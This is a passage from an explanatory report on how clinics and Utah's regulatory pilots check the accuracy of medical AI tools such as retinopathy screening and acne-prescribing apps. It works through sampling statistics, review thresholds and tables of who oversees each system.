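A clinic might not recognize a serious failure from the number of positive results and the share that specialists confirm, because a lower disease rate can change both figures in much the same way. If the software's sensitivity fell from 87 to 50 percent in a clinic where 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, positive results would drop from 171 to about 134, and the share confirmed would drop from 51 to 37 percent. If the software worked as expected but only 50 of the 1,000 patients had the disease, the clinic would get about 132 positive results, a third of them correct. Specialists would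 see similar results in both cases, even though the software would miss 50 patients in the first and only six or seven in the second.

To tell them apart, somebody has to look at patients with negative results. The clinic must choose them at random, because nobody can reliably judge the rest from the cases that worried the staff. Even then, an overread can't find damage that the photographs don't show. Sending a small random group of cleared patients for a dilated exam would be a better test, but it would be expensive and some patients wouldn't go. A cheaper addition is to look up the old photographs whenever an eye doctor later diagnoses retinopathy in a patient the software had cleared.

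### How many clinics do any of this?

Small practices are unlikely to monitor their AI tools better than hospitals do, though the evidence is indirect. Hospitals have told ECRI that they lack a consistent way to know whether their AI tools perform as intended, and small practices have fewer staff and no specialists. UI Health has an eye clinician review every patient's images, and Stanford tracks how many exams each camera completes, but both are academic centers with their own eye departments.

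ECRI (2026) surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Thirty-one percent had encountered an incorrect or misleading AI output in the past year, 34 percent had not, and 35 percent were unsure, even though their jobs involve knowing about such errors. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. The sample is small, and the tools were mostly note-taking software, decision support and chatbots. ECRI has opened its free, confidential reporting network to AI errors and near misses, so physicians' offices can now report problems there that the law doesn't require them to disclose.

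### How much a sample can prove

Suppose reviewers check *n* cases and find no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that the record leaves reasonably possible, at 95 percent confidence:

***p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n* when *n* is large**

| Relevant cases with no failures | True failure rate could still be |
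|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |

Reviewers can tell whether a system avoids a failure only from cases in which that failure could have happened. For example, a thousand cases involving men would not show whether an app stops when a patient is pregnant.

If reviewers check only a random 10 percent of cases, each error has a 90 percent chance of being left out, so the chance that the sample includes at least one of *k* errors is 1 − 0.9ᵏ. That chance is 41 percent with five errors and reaches 90 percent with about 22.

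#### Utah's thresholds

Nolla's acne app needs 95 percent agreement with physicians to leave its first stage. If the app and physicians agree in 95 of 100 cases, the true rate could be from about 89 to 98 percent. An app with a true rate of 90 percent would have about a 6 percent chance of passing. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is above 95 percent would require agreement in at least 99 of the 100 cases.

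The rule against missed hard stops may be the weaker test, even though it sounds stricter. If ten of the first 100 patients had a condition that should have stopped the app, and it caught all ten, it could still miss 26 percent of such patients over time. Utah could fix this by having testers submit a few hundred made-up cases with pregnancies, severe acne and other hard stops before the app advances. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy already says that outside auditors stress-test the safeguards and review de-identified decision logs, so it would only need to set the number of test cases.

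Doctronic's threshold of 250 prescriptions in each drug group is more informative. But even if 250 renewals produced no serious mistakes, the true rate could still be 12 serious mistakes per 1,000 renewals.

Reviews are most likely to miss errors in Nolla's third stage, when physicians check a tenth of cases each month. If the app treated 500 patients a month and got five badly wrong, a month's sample would have a 41 percent chance of including at least one of the five. Reaching a 90 percent chance would take between four and five months, and by then about 22 patients would have received the wrong treatment. These figures assume that reviewers recognize every error they see. If automation bias or incomplete information made them overlook half, the chance of catching an error in one month would fall to 23 percent, and about 45 patients would have received the wrong treatment by the time it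 reached 90 percent.

A fixed percentage also works badly for a small service. If the app treats 40 patients in a month, reviewers check four, and finding no failures among them is consistent with a failure rate as high as 53 percent. Requiring a minimum number of reviewed cases would solve that. The state has other sources of warning. Patients can ask for a free consultation with a physician at any hour, and companies file monthly safety summaries and quarterly reports that cover hard stops and complaints. Both help with problems that patients notice, such as a burning rash, but the random sample matters most for problems nobody complains about.

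#### Negative eye results

If the software performs as it did in its trial, about 1.6 percent of its negative results will be wrong in a clinic where 10 percent of patients have more-than-mild retinopathy. A specialist who reviews the images behind 100 randomly chosen negative results should find one or two missed cases, but has about a one in five chance of finding none.

Finding no missed cases in a sample of 100 would suggest that sensitivity is at least about 78 percent, if the specialist detects all the disease and referred patients' results match the trial. Finding two, almost exactly the number expected from the trial, would fit a sensitivity anywhere from 60 to 98 percent. A sample of this size can therefore reveal a large drop in sensitivity but not a gradual decline. If sensitivity had fallen to 50 percent, the specialist would expect to find about six missed cases and would almost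 certainly find at least one.

A 10 percent sample is of little use to a small clinic. At the Boston sites' average volume and success rate, 200 attempted exams give about 119 negative results, of which roughly two are wrong. A tenth of the negatives is 12 patients, and the chance that they include either missed case is about one in five. It would be better for the clinic to have all 119 overread once, or to pool its images with those from other clinics that use the same camera and software version. Across a large system, 300 overreads that found no errors would suggest that less than about 1 percent of negatives are wrong. Pooling can hide problems at one site, so each clinic still needs to track its own rates of ungradable and positive results.

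### Who still looks

The eye exam has been in use far longer than the other systems, yet in an ordinary clinic it has the fewest required checks on individual results. Utah's agreements specify when physicians must take over again, but a clinic that runs the eye exam has to write that rule itself.

| Deployment | Who sees the individual result | Who sees samples | Who can stop the system | What triggers that |
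|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye exam, ordinary clinic | A primary care clinician sees the result, but no expert sees the images unless the clinic arranges it | Nobody, unless the clinic pays for overreads | The clinic; the manufacturer or FDA through a recall | A recall, or a limit the clinic has set |
| Eye exam, UI Health | An eye clinician, within a week | No sample needed, since the clinician reviews every case | As above | As above, plus disagreements the reviewer finds |
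| Eye exam, Temple Health | An optometrist at some exams, looking for other eye diseases | No routine retinopathy sample described | As above | As above |
| Nolla, stage 1 | Two physicians, before the prescription goes out | State and outside auditors | Nolla; the state, at any time | A missed benchmark blocks the next stage; the state needs no reason to end the pilot |
| Nolla, stage 2 | A physician, within about a week afterwards | State and outside auditors | As in stage 1 | A severe adverse event, data breach or critical failure returns every case to prior review |
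| Nolla, stage 3 | Usually nobody | Physicians, at least 10 percent a month; auditors | As in stage 1 | As in stage 2 |
| Doctronic, first phase (initial term ended October 2026) | One physician before the renewal, or two if the first disagrees | State and independent reviewers | Doctronic; the state, at any time | The state needs no reason to end the pilot |
| Expect Fitness, first phase | A physical therapist | State and outside auditors | Expect Fitness; the state, at any time | As in Nolla's pilot |
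| Dentacor | A hygienist, plus a dentist if the hygienist and AI disagree | State auditors | Dentacor; the state, at any time | A disagreement stops the single diagnosis; the state needs no reason to end the pilot |
| Akido | A doctor, usually the same day, before approving treatment | Akido, in its own tests | The doctor for one case; Akido for the whole system | The doctor's or company's own judgment |
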